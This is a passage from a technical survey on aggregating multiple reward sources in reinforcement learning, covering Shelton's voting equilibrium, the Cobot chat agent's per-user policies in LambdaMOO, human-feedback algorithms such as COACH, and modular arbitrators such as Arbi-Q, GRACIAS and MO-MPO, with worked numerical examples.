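In an example with three sources, one situation and two actions, the sources' ideal probabilities for the first action are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. With only one situation, each source puts all its effort there, and the policy is the plain average of the three votes.

The votes start at the sources' ideals. In the first round, source 1 wants a lower probability than the others are voting for, so it votes 0. Source 3 wants a higher one and votes 1. Source 2 needs the three votes to add up to 1.8, and the other two add up to 1.1, so it votes 0.7. In the second round, the others' votes add up to 1, so source 2 votes 0.8. After that, no source can do better by changing its vote, and the policy is (0 + 0.8 + 1) / 3 = 0.6.

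If source 3 multiplies all its rewards by 1,000, the fitted scale constant k₃ becomes 1,000 times as large, but source 3's ideal is still 0.9. The votes don't depend on k₃, so the policy stays at 0.6. Source 3 was already voting 1, the maximum, and larger rewards can't raise that limit. If sources 1 and 3 both leave, the algorithm recomputes source 2's vote as 0.6, its actual ideal, instead of keeping the 0.8 it needed when they were present.

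The result is closer to the median rule that the residents could use to agree on a volume than to an average of the ideals, which would be about 0.57. If the policy settles at some probability m, every source that wants more than m is already voting 1, and every source that wants less is already voting 0. So m is the point at which the share of sources wanting more than m falls to m or below. Here that point is 0.6, because two of the three sources want more just below it and only one does just above it.

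We can find this point by adding fixed phantom votes at 1/3 and 2/3 to the three ideals and taking the median. Here the five numbers are 0.2, 1/3, 0.6, 2/3 and 0.9, so the median is 0.6. With n sources, the phantom votes are at 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n.

The phantom votes protect minorities. If the ideals were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the ordinary median would be 0.2, and source 3 would have no influence. Under Shelton's votes the policy is 1/3, because source 3 can vote 1 and the others can't vote below 0. If each source always wants one of the two actions, each action's probability is the share of sources that want it, as in a random dictatorship with equal chances.

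### Delivering to three places

Shelton tested the algorithm on two simulated problems. In both, the agent alternated between learning and acting, in periods called epochs. At the start of each epoch, the agent computed the equilibrium policy from its current estimates, but with some probability it used a randomly chosen policy instead, to keep exploring. It followed the policy for a fixed number of steps, then added the results to its data and refitted the estimates.

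The first problem was a version of a classic delivery task. The agent picks up cargo at state 1 and can deliver it to three places, on the left, right and bottom. Each place has its own reward source, which gives 1 for a delivery there and 0 at every other step. From state 5 the agent can go to state 1 or any of the three delivery places. It can't observe whether it is carrying cargo or remember where it has been, so its best policy for a single source is to choose at random between loading and delivering.

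The agent trained for 300 epochs of 200 steps, while the probability of a random policy fell from 0.5 to 0.1. It put all effort into state 5. It correctly estimated that each source's ideal policy split evenly between loading and going to that source's delivery point. In equilibrium, however, each source voted mainly for its own delivery point to counter the votes of the other two. The resulting policy chose the four destinations about equally often.

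When Shelton removed the left source, the agent kept its estimates of the other two, recomputed the votes and changed its policy to match, without further training. He considered this the most important result.

The exact equilibrium is easy to calculate if every round trip from state 5 takes the same time. The agent delivers to a given place when its previous trip was to load and its present trip is to that place, so the delivery rate per trip is the product of the probabilities of those two trips. The table gives the results for several policies, the last of which averages the sources' ideals.

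| Policy in state 5 | Chance of loading | Chance of each delivery point in use | Deliveries per 1,000 trips, per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source present | 1/2 | 1/2 | 250 |
| Equilibrium with two sources | 1/3 | 1/3 | 111 |
| Equilibrium with three sources | 1/4 | 1/4 | 63 |
| Average of the three ideals | 1/2 | 1/6 | 83 |

In the three-source equilibrium, each source puts a quarter of its vote on loading and three-quarters on its own delivery point. Every source would get a third more deliveries if the agent averaged their ideals instead. All three benefit from loading, whoever votes for it, so each source's best response is to leave some of the voting for loading to the others. All three could do better by changing their votes together, but an equilibrium ensures only that no source can do better by changing its votes alone.

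Adding up the rewards would also make the agent load half the time, for a total of 250 deliveries per 1,000 trips. But the total is the same however the agent divides the deliveries among the sources, so serving only the left source scores as well as serving all three.

### The one-way door

The second problem has more states, so it tests whether the sources allocate their limited votes sensibly. States 1 to 9 form a row with a one-way door at each end. After going through either door, the agent has to return to state 5, in the middle, by a lower path. Source 1 rewards it for entering state 1, on the left, and source 2 for entering state 9, on the right. One time in ten, the agent moves opposite to the direction it chose.

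Shelton trained the agent for 1,000 epochs of 100 steps, while the probability of a random policy fell from 0.5 to 0.015. The estimates showed that source 1 cared most about the states on the left and source 2 about those on the right. The sources preferred opposite directions everywhere in the upper row, but agreed that the agent should return to state 5 on the lower path.

State 5 was important to both sources and they disagreed about it, so both spent most of their effort there. They needed little effort where they agreed or where only one of them had a strong opinion. As a result, the agent chose a direction at random in state 5, went quickly round the loop in that direction, and came back to choose again. If Shelton removed one source, the agent switched to the ideal policy of the other.

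Averaging the ideal policies works better than voting in the delivery problem but does badly here. In the upper row, source 1's ideal policy always goes left and source 2's always goes right, so the average policy goes left or right with equal probability at every step. From state 5, the agent would take 16 steps on average to reach one of the doors, compared with about five if it picked a side and kept going. Picking a side at random once per loop would share the agent between the sources as well as voting does, but the agent has no memory, so it can't keep track of whose turn it is.

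An agent that maximizes the sum of rewards has no reason to alternate between the loops, because they mirror each other and circling one forever earns the same total. If source 1 doubles its rewards, the left loop earns a higher total and the agent should never go right. Under the voting scheme, the doubling changes only the fitted scale of source 1's rewards.

Both simulations used programmed rewards instead of human raters. The delivery problem took 60,000 steps, so three people would each have had to score every step to teach the agent a single four-way choice. At the time, Shelton was also working on Cobot, a chat agent that learned from its users' rewards.

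### What the votes would do with the household's compromise

The original household choice of programme has one situation and three options. On a scale from 0 to 1, A scores X, Y and Z at 1, 0 and 0.6, while B scores them at 0, 1 and 0.9. If the agent knew these returns exactly, A's best response to any vote by B would be to put everything on X, since moving probability p from X to Z would lower A's expected score by 0.4p. B would likewise put everything on Y. The policy would then choose X or Y at even odds, as random dictatorship does, although both residents prefer Z to an even chance of X or Y.

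Neither A nor B can reach Z alone. If A switches its whole vote to Z while B still votes for Y, A's return falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The delivery problem had the same weakness, since each source left the shared task of loading partly to the others.

Shelton's estimator softens this result because it fits a curved function to linear returns. If the agent has tried policies drawn evenly at random, the least-squares fit puts A's ideal at about 70% X and 30% Z, although A would be happiest with X all the time. It puts B's ideal at about 54% Y and 46% Z. The algorithm then shows Z about a quarter of the time. This share comes from the poor fit and would change if the agent had tried a different set of policies.

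### Which changes of scale the method withstands

Shelton wanted a method that would withstand any monotonic change to a source's returns. The equilibrium itself does, because a source's best response is the vote that gives it the highest return, and a change that preserves the order of the returns doesn't affect which vote that is. If the agent knew how each source ranked all possible policies, it could find the same equilibria from the rankings alone. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the method selects a policy without producing a collective ranking.

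The estimator, however, uses the sizes of the returns. An affine change to them is harmless because the constants kₛ and bₛ absorb the multiplier and the added constant. They cannot absorb a nonlinear change, so least squares fits the altered gaps between returns as if they reflected the source's preferences.

In the three-source case, suppose the agent has tried policies with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for the first action, and source 2's returns from them were 0, 10 and 8.66. The formula fits these returns exactly with an ideal of 0.6. The table shows the effect of source 2 reporting its returns differently while the other two sources keep their ideals of 0.2 and 0.9.

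| Change to source 2's returns | Returns at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Estimated ideal | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 10, 8.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Multiply by 1,000 and add 500 | 500, 10,500, 9,160 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cube | 0, 1,000, about 650 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Cubing the returns preserves their order but moves the policy from 0.6 to 0.56. So Shelton's implementation is invariant to affine changes, but only the algorithm's underlying equilibrium is invariant to all monotonic ones. An estimator that used only the order of the returns could in principle make the implementation invariant to all monotonic changes too.

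The simulations could not have revealed this, because every reward in the delivery problem is either 0 or 1, and any order-preserving change to two numbers is affine. Shelton also reports no run in which a source changed its scale, so his case for invariance rests on the algorithm's design.

The limit on each source's influence holds whatever numbers the source gives, because its votes always add up to 1 in each situation and its efforts add up to 1 overall. The estimate of its preferences is much less robust, since a curved scale can make the agent misjudge what the source wants.

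### Can a source gain by lying?

Shelton also claims that "no source could do better by 'lying' about its true reward function", because the algorithm already casts each source's votes in that source's best interest.

This holds in the three-source case. If the agent averaged the reported ideals, source 1 could pull the policy from 0.57 down to 0.5 by reporting 0 instead of 0.2. Shelton's algorithm already exaggerates source 1's position by setting its vote to 0. If source 1 reports any ideal below 0.6, the policy stays at 0.6, and if it reports a higher one, the policy moves further from what source 1 wants.

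It doesn't hold in general, because a Nash equilibrium rules out gains only while the other votes stay fixed. A source that lies about its rewards changes the agent's estimate of that source's preferences, and the algorithm then recomputes everyone's votes.

Suppose a different person sets the rewards for each of the three delivery points, and the person on the left starts rewarding every visit, whether or not the agent brings cargo. The agent infers that this person wants it to go left all the time, and casts that person's whole vote for going left. If the other votes stayed the same, the lie would hurt the person who told it, because the agent would load cargo too seldom and make only about 56 deliveries to the left per 1,000 trips instead of 63.

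But the other two sources still need cargo, so their best response is to raise their votes for loading from a quarter to a third. The agent now loads on 2/9 of its trips and goes left on 1/3, which gives the left source about 74 deliveries per 1,000 trips and the other two about 49 each. The left source gains by lying because the other two make up part of the missing votes for loading.

If all three people tell the same lie, the agent never loads and nobody gets any deliveries. Shelton's guarantee is therefore weaker than strategy-proofness, which researchers later tried to achieve in RLHF. It ensures that a source's votes are cast well given everyone else's votes, but it gives the source no general reason to report its rewards honestly.

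## A chat agent trained by 254 users (2000–2006)

Cobot, the chat agent that Shelton helped develop, learned from real people in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Users there move between rooms, talk to whoever is present, and type commands called verbs to simulate actions such as hugging somebody. Cobot connected as an ordinary user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held five to twenty people. As with the household television, people came and went, and everyone in the room saw what the agent did.

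At first Cobot only responded to users, by chatting and answering questions about who interacted with whom. In May 2000 its developers added actions that it took unprompted, and let users reward or punish it for them. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes the experiment, which ran from 10 May to 10 October. Before the launch, the researchers and a few friendly users tested the software in a private room, partly to find out how often it could speak without annoying people.

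### Nine actions and two kinds of feedback

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions:

- stay silent (one action)
- start a topic, by proposing sports, proposing politics, or quoting a sentence from the sports or politics pages of the *Boston Globe* (four actions)
- start a "roll call" using either a noun or a verb phrase from the recent conversation (two actions)
- comment on the state of the room, for example by remarking that it was quiet (one action)
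- introduce two users whom it had never seen interact (one action)

Roll calls were a local word game. A user might announce a "tired of Lewinsky roll call", and everyone who was tired of hearing about Monica Lewinsky would join in.

Users could give explicit feedback with two verbs, *reward* and *punish*. The developers also counted some everyday verbs as implicit feedback, such as *hug* for approval and *spank* for disapproval, but gave them smaller values. If a user repeated a verb, Cobot added up the values. It credited all feedback to its latest unprompted action, which caused some errors because users sometimes meant to reward a reply in conversation.

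### A separate policy for each user

The developers learned a separate value function for each user, which estimated the long-run reward from each action in each situation. They could have learned a single function from everybody's feedback, but Isbell, Shelton and colleagues give three reasons in *Cobot* for learning separate ones.

The first was that users have different tastes, so the agent needs to know who is in the room. A shared value function could have taken the list of people present as an extra input, but the agent would then have had to learn how much identity matters.

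Second, feedback was scarce. In *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) reported fewer than 700 training examples a month and expected users to lose interest quickly if their training had no visible effect. Recording whether each of about 250 people was present would have created up to 2²⁵⁰ combinations to learn about.

The third reason was that the developers expected a few users to do far more training than the others, and did not want those users' preferences to dominate Cobot's behaviour.

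Each user's learner had its own description of the situation, including how active the user was, how many of the user's usual companions were present, which room Cobot was in, and whether anyone had recently started a roll call. Cobot drew its next action from a mixture of the policies learned for the users present, following Shelton's work on combining reward sources.

### What Cobot learned in five months

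Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions, and users gave feedback on 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer and only 15 to 50 or more. User M, one of the most active, responded to 594, nearly a fifth of the actions that received feedback. User S, another dedicated trainer, responded to 69.

For the vast majority of users, the learned policy chose all nine actions about equally often. Isbell and colleagues thought that most had given too little feedback to reveal strong preferences, and that some may not have had any. M and S were exceptions. The table compares their policies by *entropy*, which is 0 for a policy that always takes the same action and 2.2 for one that chooses evenly among nine.

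| | User M | User S | Uniform policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that received feedback | 594 | 69 | – |
| Total feedback, ignoring sign | 607.63 | 105.93 | – |
| Average feedback per response | 1.02 | 1.54 | – |
| Favourite kind of action | Roll calls | Social commentary | – |
| Probability of that kind | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.22 for roll calls, 0.11 for commentary |
| Entropy | 0.03 | 1.93 | 2.2 |

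M's entropy is so low that nearly all the probability must have been on one of the two kinds of roll call. An even split between them would have given an entropy of about 0.7.

The averages are also a real example of the residents' dial problem. S's feedback per response was 50% larger than M's, and we can't tell from the totals whether S felt more strongly or just typed the command more often.

Isbell and colleagues ranked the nine actions by M's average rewards and by M's learned policy, and found near-perfect agreement between the two rankings. The agreement for S was also very strong. Since each policy was learned from the same feedback it was compared with, this shows that the learning worked as designed but doesn't measure whether M and S enjoyed the result. The developers also found that when M or S was in the room, Cobot's choices shifted significantly towards that user's favourite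 actions, compared with its overall behaviour, and became more even again when the user left.

A few users' policies also depended on the circumstances. User O especially disliked roll calls when Cobot kept repeating them. User P followed Cobot to its home room, which was usually empty, and trained it there, showing different preferences than in the Living Room. Because Cobot kept users' policies separate, this training could change only P's policy, whereas with a shared value function it could have affected what Cobot did for everyone else.

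### Why average reward fell

The usual sign of successful reinforcement learning is a rise in average reward. Cobot's average reward fell, even though its policies for M and S came to match their preferences. Isbell and colleagues gave two explanations. One was that tastes changed, because LambdaMOO's users valued novelty and could come to find an exciting new feature irritating. The other was that users who were satisfied with Cobot's behavior felt no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake.

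The total amount of feedback, ignoring its sign, also fell, both for all users together and for M and S individually. If users had been punishing Cobot more and more, we would expect this total to stay level or rise. But M and S may also have grown tired of training. Isbell and colleagues report that users who were fed up with Cobot could instead *gag* it, which hid its messages from them, or use a *silence* verb, which stopped it from speaking aloud to anyone for a while. A lack of feedback could therefore mean that a user was happy, bored or no longer listening.

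This is a problem even for comparisons within one person's rewards. Suppose a user gives 1 for every roll call while roll calls make up 22% of Cobot's actions, then stops giving rewards once they make up 99%. The user's average reward falls from 0.22 to 0 even though the user prefers the second policy. A method that infers preferences from average rewards, as Shelton's estimator does, would rank the two policies in the wrong order. Invariance to monotonic transforms doesn't help, because this change reverses the order.

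### How much control a decided user had

Because each user had a separate policy, M's 594 responses did not give M a larger share of the mixture. But most of the other users' policies were so close to uniform that they did little to offset M's.

Suppose M and four other users are in the room, and Cobot takes a plain average of their five policies. If the other four policies are uniform, Cobot starts a roll call 38% of the time, compared with 22% when M is away. If the other four users clearly prefer other actions, M can raise roll calls only to about 20%. Even though each policy counts equally, users who give enough feedback to reveal a clear preference have more effect on the agent than those who don't. In a room of twenty where the other nineteen policies are uniform, M's presence raises roll calls only from 22% to 26%.

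Shelton's full voting algorithm would give M less control than a plain average. It treats a uniform policy as a wish for variety, even if the policy is uniform only because the user gave little feedback. The four other users would all vote against M's favourite roll call, reducing the total for both kinds of roll call to 30%. With nine or more people in the room, the others could cancel M's vote entirely. The Cobot papers describe a mixture and refer to Shelton for the details, so it is unclear whether Cobot computed this equilibrium.

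The size of a user's rewards may also have affected the mixture. Cobot chose actions with higher estimated values more often. Softmax, a common rule for this, makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If one action has a value of 1 and the other eight have 0, softmax chooses the first 25% of the time. Doubling the user's rewards would double the values and raise this to 48%, though the user's preferences haven't changed. The user's share of the mixture would stay the same, but the policy learned from that user would favor the first action more strongly. Isbell and colleagues report no test in which a user changed the scale of their rewards.

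The developers also didn't run a version of Cobot that summed everyone's rewards or learned one shared value function, so the experiment can't show how much the separate policies reduced M's influence, or whether the other users were better off as a result. They considered it "virtually impossible" to replicate experiments in a community like LambdaMOO, and in 2000 they called their results "preliminary but compelling".

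### Later experiments with human trainers

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites Cobot among several studies in which trainers gave less feedback over time. Fatigue could explain this as well as satisfaction could, so the researchers designed an experiment that separates the two.

They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, labelled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. In the first two rounds, the dog's behaviour was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, every group saw the same alright behaviour, which avoided the green squares but took a longer route than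 necessary. The table shows how participants rated the first step of that round.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to reward the step if it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and to punish it otherwise. The ratings in the bad group differed reliably from those in the other two groups, which did not differ reliably from each other. Fatigue can't easily explain this difference, since all the groups had already trained the dog for two rounds. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) also reports that people adapt their teaching to whether a robot makes errors.

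This also makes it harder to combine several people's feedback. Two raters who have the same tastes and use the scale the same way may give the same action rewards of opposite sign if they have seen the agent behave differently beforehand. This could easily happen in a place like the Living Room, where people arrive at different times.

Ho et al. (2015) formalised two ways to interpret a trainer's feedback. When parents give a child a sticker for using the toilet, they may expect the child to want as many stickers as possible, or to understand that using the toilet was right. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, agents that treat feedback as a reward to maximise often learn unintended behaviour, because they find cycles of actions that keep earning praise.

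Their own algorithm, COACH, assumes that feedback measures an action's *advantage* over the agent's current behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected return if the policy chooses the first action too. As the agent learns to choose a almost every time, V(s) approaches Q(s, a) and the advantage approaches zero. A trainer who gives feedback in this way will therefore give less of it as the agent improves, which fits the pattern in M's and S's feedback. COACH makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, and it leaves the policy unchanged when there is no feedback.

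An earlier algorithm, TAMER, treats feedback as a lasting measure of how good an action is, so weaker praise can undo what it has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still whenever it saw a ball, then rewarded it once for doing so. TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still, and the robot drove forward. In a wider test, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned three of them. The trainer in that test was one of the researchers, who knew how to use the kinds of feedback COACH supports.

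COACH doesn't make different trainers' scales comparable. It adjusts the policy in proportion to the feedback, so if several people trained the same policy, someone who doubled every reward would move it twice as far each time.

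## Agents built from modules with different reward scales (2003–2021)

An agent built from *modules* that each learn one goal from their own reward signal can face the problem of incomparable scales even without human raters. Charles Isbell, one of Cobot's developers, went on to study such agents. A standard example is a bunny that must find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares.

Dividing the task makes it easier to learn. The bunny, the food and the wolf can each be on any square, which gives 25³ = 15,625 situations. A food module needs only the positions of the bunny and the food, and a wolf module needs only those of the bunny and the wolf, so each has 625 situations to learn. But the bunny can make only one move at a time, so the agent also needs an *arbitrator*, a rule that turns the modules' preferences into a single action.

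### Adding the modules' action values

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had each module report its Q-value, or expected return, for every action. The arbitrator adds the modules' Q-values and selects the action with the largest total:

Q_joint(s, a) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(sᵢ, a),

where sᵢ is the part of situation s that module i observes. GM-Sarsa, which Sprague and Ballard published in the same year, uses the same rule.

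Russell and Zimdars showed that adding the modules' Q-values gives the best policy for the agent as a whole if every module learns them with Sarsa, but not if the modules use Q-learning. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, a module estimates an action's value as r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the immediate reward plus the discounted value of its own best next action. This is too optimistic if another module may determine the next move. Sarsa instead uses r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

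"Best" here means the highest total reward, so the result is useful only if the modules' rewards have a common unit. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (Simpkins, 2017) gives an example in which the bunny, the wolf and the food stand in a row from left to right. The food module receives 1 for food and −0.1 for any other step. The wolf module receives −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. With a discount rate of 0.9, the Q-values are as follows.

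| | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| Food module | −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62 | −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.80 |
| Wolf module | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 0.5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.40 |
| Total | 1.57 | 0.40 |
| Total if the food module's rewards are 10 times as large | 7.15 | 7.60 |

Simpkins prints 0.72 instead of 0.62, but the error doesn't change the outcome. The bunny moves left to safety with the original rewards, but with the larger food rewards it moves right and the wolf eats it. It switches direction once the multiplier exceeds 7.5.

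Adding a constant to all of one module's rewards does no harm in a task that never ends, because it shifts the module's Q-values for every action by the same amount.

A single team can give all its modules comparable rewards. According to *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019), every earlier application had come from a single team. Simpkins and Isbell wanted programmers to be able to reuse other people's modules, as they do with other software, without first adjusting the rewards.

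### Five conditions for an arbitrator

*On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming* (Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, 2006) treats the agent as a society of modules and applies Arrow's theorem to it. In Simpkins and Isbell's restatement, an ideal arbitrator would meet five conditions. Four are versions of Arrow's conditions. The arbitrator must handle any set of modules, take an action if every module prefers it, satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, and not let one module always get its way. The fifth, *scale invariance*, means that multiplying one module's Q-values doesn't change the agent's action.

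No arbitrator can meet all five conditions if the agent has three or more actions, and the bunny has four. As with people's utilities, having Q-values instead of rankings doesn't help if each module's scale can change separately.

Adding the modules' Q-values violates scale invariance, and so can letting a single module choose each action. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) describes two older rules that do the latter. Top-Q follows the module with the highest Q-value for any action, and W-learning follows the module that would lose most if the agent didn't take that module's best action. In Simpkins's example, both rules follow the wolf module, whose highest Q-value is 0.95 against the food module's 0.80, and whose possible loss is 1.35 against 0.18. Multiplying the food module's rewards by 10 raises its highest Q-value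 to 8 and its possible loss to 1.8, so both rules follow it instead and send the bunny into the wolf.

The Borda count and Nash's product are unaffected by changes of scale, but they violate independence. Lotteries also avoid the theorem, which applies to arbitrators that rank the actions in a definite order. But in the example, a random dictatorship that picks each module with equal probability would send the bunny into the wolf half the time. Shelton's effort budgets would let the wolf module concentrate its votes on such dangerous moments, although the food module could still put some probability on moving right.

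Bhat and colleagues preferred to relax non-dictatorship. They proposed a "benevolent dictator", a special module that decides between the others, but didn't specify how it should decide.

### Learning which module to follow

Simpkins and Isbell supplied the missing algorithm, Arbi-Q. Its arbitrator is itself a reinforcement learner, which selects a module in each situation. The agent takes that module's highest-valued action, and the arbitrator receives a reward for the result. This reward represents the agent's overall goal and need not be related to the modules' rewards.

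The bunny's arbitrator receives a reward of 1 for food, 0.5 for a step without food or wolf, and 0 for meeting the wolf. In Simpkins's example, following the food module is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, while following the wolf module is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The arbitrator therefore follows the wolf module, and the bunny moves left. Making the food module's rewards 10 times as large changes neither number, because moving right still has that module's highest Q-value. Any change that preserves the order of a module's Q-values leaves the agent's behaviour the same.

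Under Bhat and colleagues' conditions, the arbitrator is the dictator. No ordinary module always determines what the agent does, since control passes between modules as the situation changes. The arbitrator decides when to switch using a separate measure of how well the agent is doing, which Arrow's framework leaves out.

Simpkins and Isbell compared Arbi-Q with GM-Sarsa in the bunny's world. The wolf module received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for any other step, while the food module's rewards were the same as in the example. They ran both algorithms with these rewards and again with the wolf module's rewards multiplied by 10, as if a programmer had swapped in somebody else's module. They paused learning at 100 points in each run to measure the agent's average score per step. GM-Sarsa settled at a lower score when the wolf module's rewards were larger. Arbi-Q did not, and its scores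 were similar to those of GM-Sarsa with comparable rewards.

The experiment tested only one change of scale, in one small world. The comparison also favoured Arbi-Q, because its arbitrator trained on the same score that Simpkins and Isbell used to judge both algorithms, while GM-Sarsa never received that score. Still, this advantage can't explain the drop in GM-Sarsa's results, and Arbi-Q's design explains why the change of scale should not affect it. All the agents learned from programmed rewards. Simpkins's thesis also includes a study with human participants, but they wrote programs for the bunny and did not rate its behaviour.

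Arbi-Q can't compromise, because it always takes the action that one module rates highest. If residents A and B each had a module in the television system, the arbitrator could show X or Y, their favourites, but never Z, which both find decent. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge this limit. Gupta and colleagues found that it mattered even in the bunny task. In their version, the wolf follows the bunny almost all the time, so the food module is never safe to follow and the wolf module never collects food. They also pointed out that in Simpkins and Isbell's graphs, Arbi-Q learned orders of magnitude more slowly than GM-Sarsa.

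### Who writes the arbitrator's reward

Arbi-Q spares programmers from having to match the modules' scales, but someone still has to write the arbitrator's reward. Simpkins and Isbell consider this a small burden, although they admit it isn't obvious how to do it. They suggest asking why the agent pursues its goals (for example, the bunny eats and avoids the wolf to live longer) or thinking of the reward as the score in a video game.

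The numbers in this reward determine how the agent trades one goal against another. Suppose one move leads to either food or the wolf, another is safe, and we ignore later steps. With a reward of 1 for food and 0.5 for a safe step, the bunny should take the risk if its chance of being eaten is below 50%. If food were worth 2, it should accept a risk of up to 75%. The programmer still has to decide how much risk to accept for food, but does so by setting the arbitrator's reward instead of the scales of the two modules.

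That tradeoff is reasonable for a bunny, whose programmer can say what it is for. In the household, the arbitrator's reward would have to specify how much A's evening counts against B's, which we don't know. If the designer summed their dial readings, the original problem would return. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) deals with an even harder case, in which the sources are ethical theories inside one agent. The paper notes that it is often unclear how to put such theories on a shared reward scale. An overall reward would have to come from some view of what is good, which is what the theories differ on.

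Gupta and colleagues kept the overall reward but allowed compromises between modules. In their deep-learning system, GRACIAS, the arbitrator gives each module a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation, rather than selecting one module. The agent takes the action with the largest weighted total, Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ. Equal weights give GM-Sarsa's rule, and a weight of 1 for one module and 0 for the others gives Arbi-Q's.

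They tested it on the bunny's world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert, again with programmed rewards. For the main comparison they chose reward scales to make the additive method do badly, so that comparison shows that the method can fail but not how often. They also ran each algorithm on the bunny's world with five different sets of scales. The additive method was unstable and scored lower on many of them. Arbi-Q was unaffected by scale, but it was slow and settled on inferior policies. GRACIAS did well throughout.

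Unlike Arbi-Q, GRACIAS has to learn a new weight for a module when the scale of that module's Q-values changes. If the Q-values become 10 times as large, dividing the weight by 10 restores the old behaviour, but the arbitrator must find that weight by trial and error. With the residents' raw scores and a weight of 1 for B, Z wins only if A's weight is between about 0.002 and 0.022.

### Limiting how far each objective moves the policy

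*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses neither a common scale nor an overall reward. Its algorithm, MO-MPO, learns a separate Q-function for each objective and improves the policy in small updates. Before each update, it computes q_k, the target action probabilities if only objective k mattered. This target maximizes the objective's expected Q-value while keeping the KL divergence from the current policy, averaged over situations, within a limit ε_k. The designer sets the limits, and a larger limit gives an objective more influence.

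The target has a simple form:

q_k(s, a) ∝ π(s, a) exp[Q_k(s, a) / η_k].

Actions with high Q-values become more likely, and the *temperature* η_k controls how much. The algorithm finds the temperature that fits the limit by minimising

g(η) = ηε_k + η Σₛ μ(s) log Σₐ π(s, a) exp[Q_k(s, a) / η],

where μ(s) is the share of time that the agent spends in situation s.

Multiplying all of objective k's Q-values by a positive constant c doesn't change the target q_k. If we write the new temperature as cη, the constant cancels inside the exponential, because cQ_k / (cη) = Q_k / η. The function to minimize becomes c × g(η), which has its minimum at the same η as before, so the best temperature is c times the old one. Adding a constant b to the Q-values only adds b to g(η), so it doesn't change the target either. MO-MPO is therefore unaffected by any positive affine change to an objective's Q-values,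 but changes that stretch some gaps between Q-values more than others can affect it.

The algorithm then fits one policy to all the targets. If there is only one situation and the policy is unrestricted, the best fit is the plain average of the targets. The table shows one update for the household, which starts from equal probabilities and gives each resident a limit of 0.01.

| | Temperature | X | Y | Z |
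|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | – | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Target for A (scores 100, 0, 60) | 286 | 38.8% | 27.4% | 33.8% |
| Target for B (scores 0, 1, 0.9) | 3.06 | 26.8% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Target for B, scores multiplied by 1,000 | 3,060 | 26.8% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| New policy | – | 32.8% | 32.3% | 34.9% |

Z gains the most even though it is nobody's favourite, and A's larger numbers give A no advantage. A second limit restricts the total change in each update, but this update falls within the limit that Abdolmaleki and colleagues used in their simplest test.

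In that test, an agent chose among three actions with two objectives. The researchers compared MO-MPO with a version of it that uses a weighted sum of the Q-values. When the rewards were comparable, the two learned similar policies, and with equal preference for the objectives, both selected an action that was best for neither. The researchers then multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20 and kept the weights the same. MO-MPO's policies didn't change, but the weighted sum always selected the best action for the first objective, even with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 that were meant to favour the second.

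A harder test used a simulated humanoid that had to run fast without wasting energy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained policies with many different weights and limits, then used a measure called hypervolume to score the range of trade-offs each method found. With the normal energy penalty, MO-MPO scored 18% higher than the weighted sum (5.9 million against 5.0 million). With a penalty 10 times as large, it scored 2.7 times as high (69 million against 26 million), and none of the weighted-sum policies ran well any more. The weighted sum scored higher on a task in which a humanoid copied recorded human movements and the objectives mostly agreed. MO-MPO also trained a real robot arm to insert a peg into a hole without pressing too hard. The rewards in all these tests came from formulas and sensors rather than human raters.

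MO-MPO's limits resemble Shelton's effort budgets. Both measure a source's influence by its effect on the agent's action probabilities, and both let a source have more effect in situations where more is at stake for it. Shelton's sources move effort between situations. MO-MPO applies its limit to the average over situations, so an objective changes the policy most where its Q-values differ most.

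But Shelton's budget limits a source's share of the finished policy, while MO-MPO's limit applies to each update separately, so over many updates even an objective with a small limit can move the policy a long way if no other objective opposes it. Shelton also gives every source the same budget, whereas in MO-MPO the designer chooses the limits. Abdolmaleki and colleagues, for example, favoured the first of two objectives by setting the limits at 0.01 and 0.002. As with the arbitrator's reward, somebody has to decide how much each objective should count, but here they can do so without knowing the reward scales.

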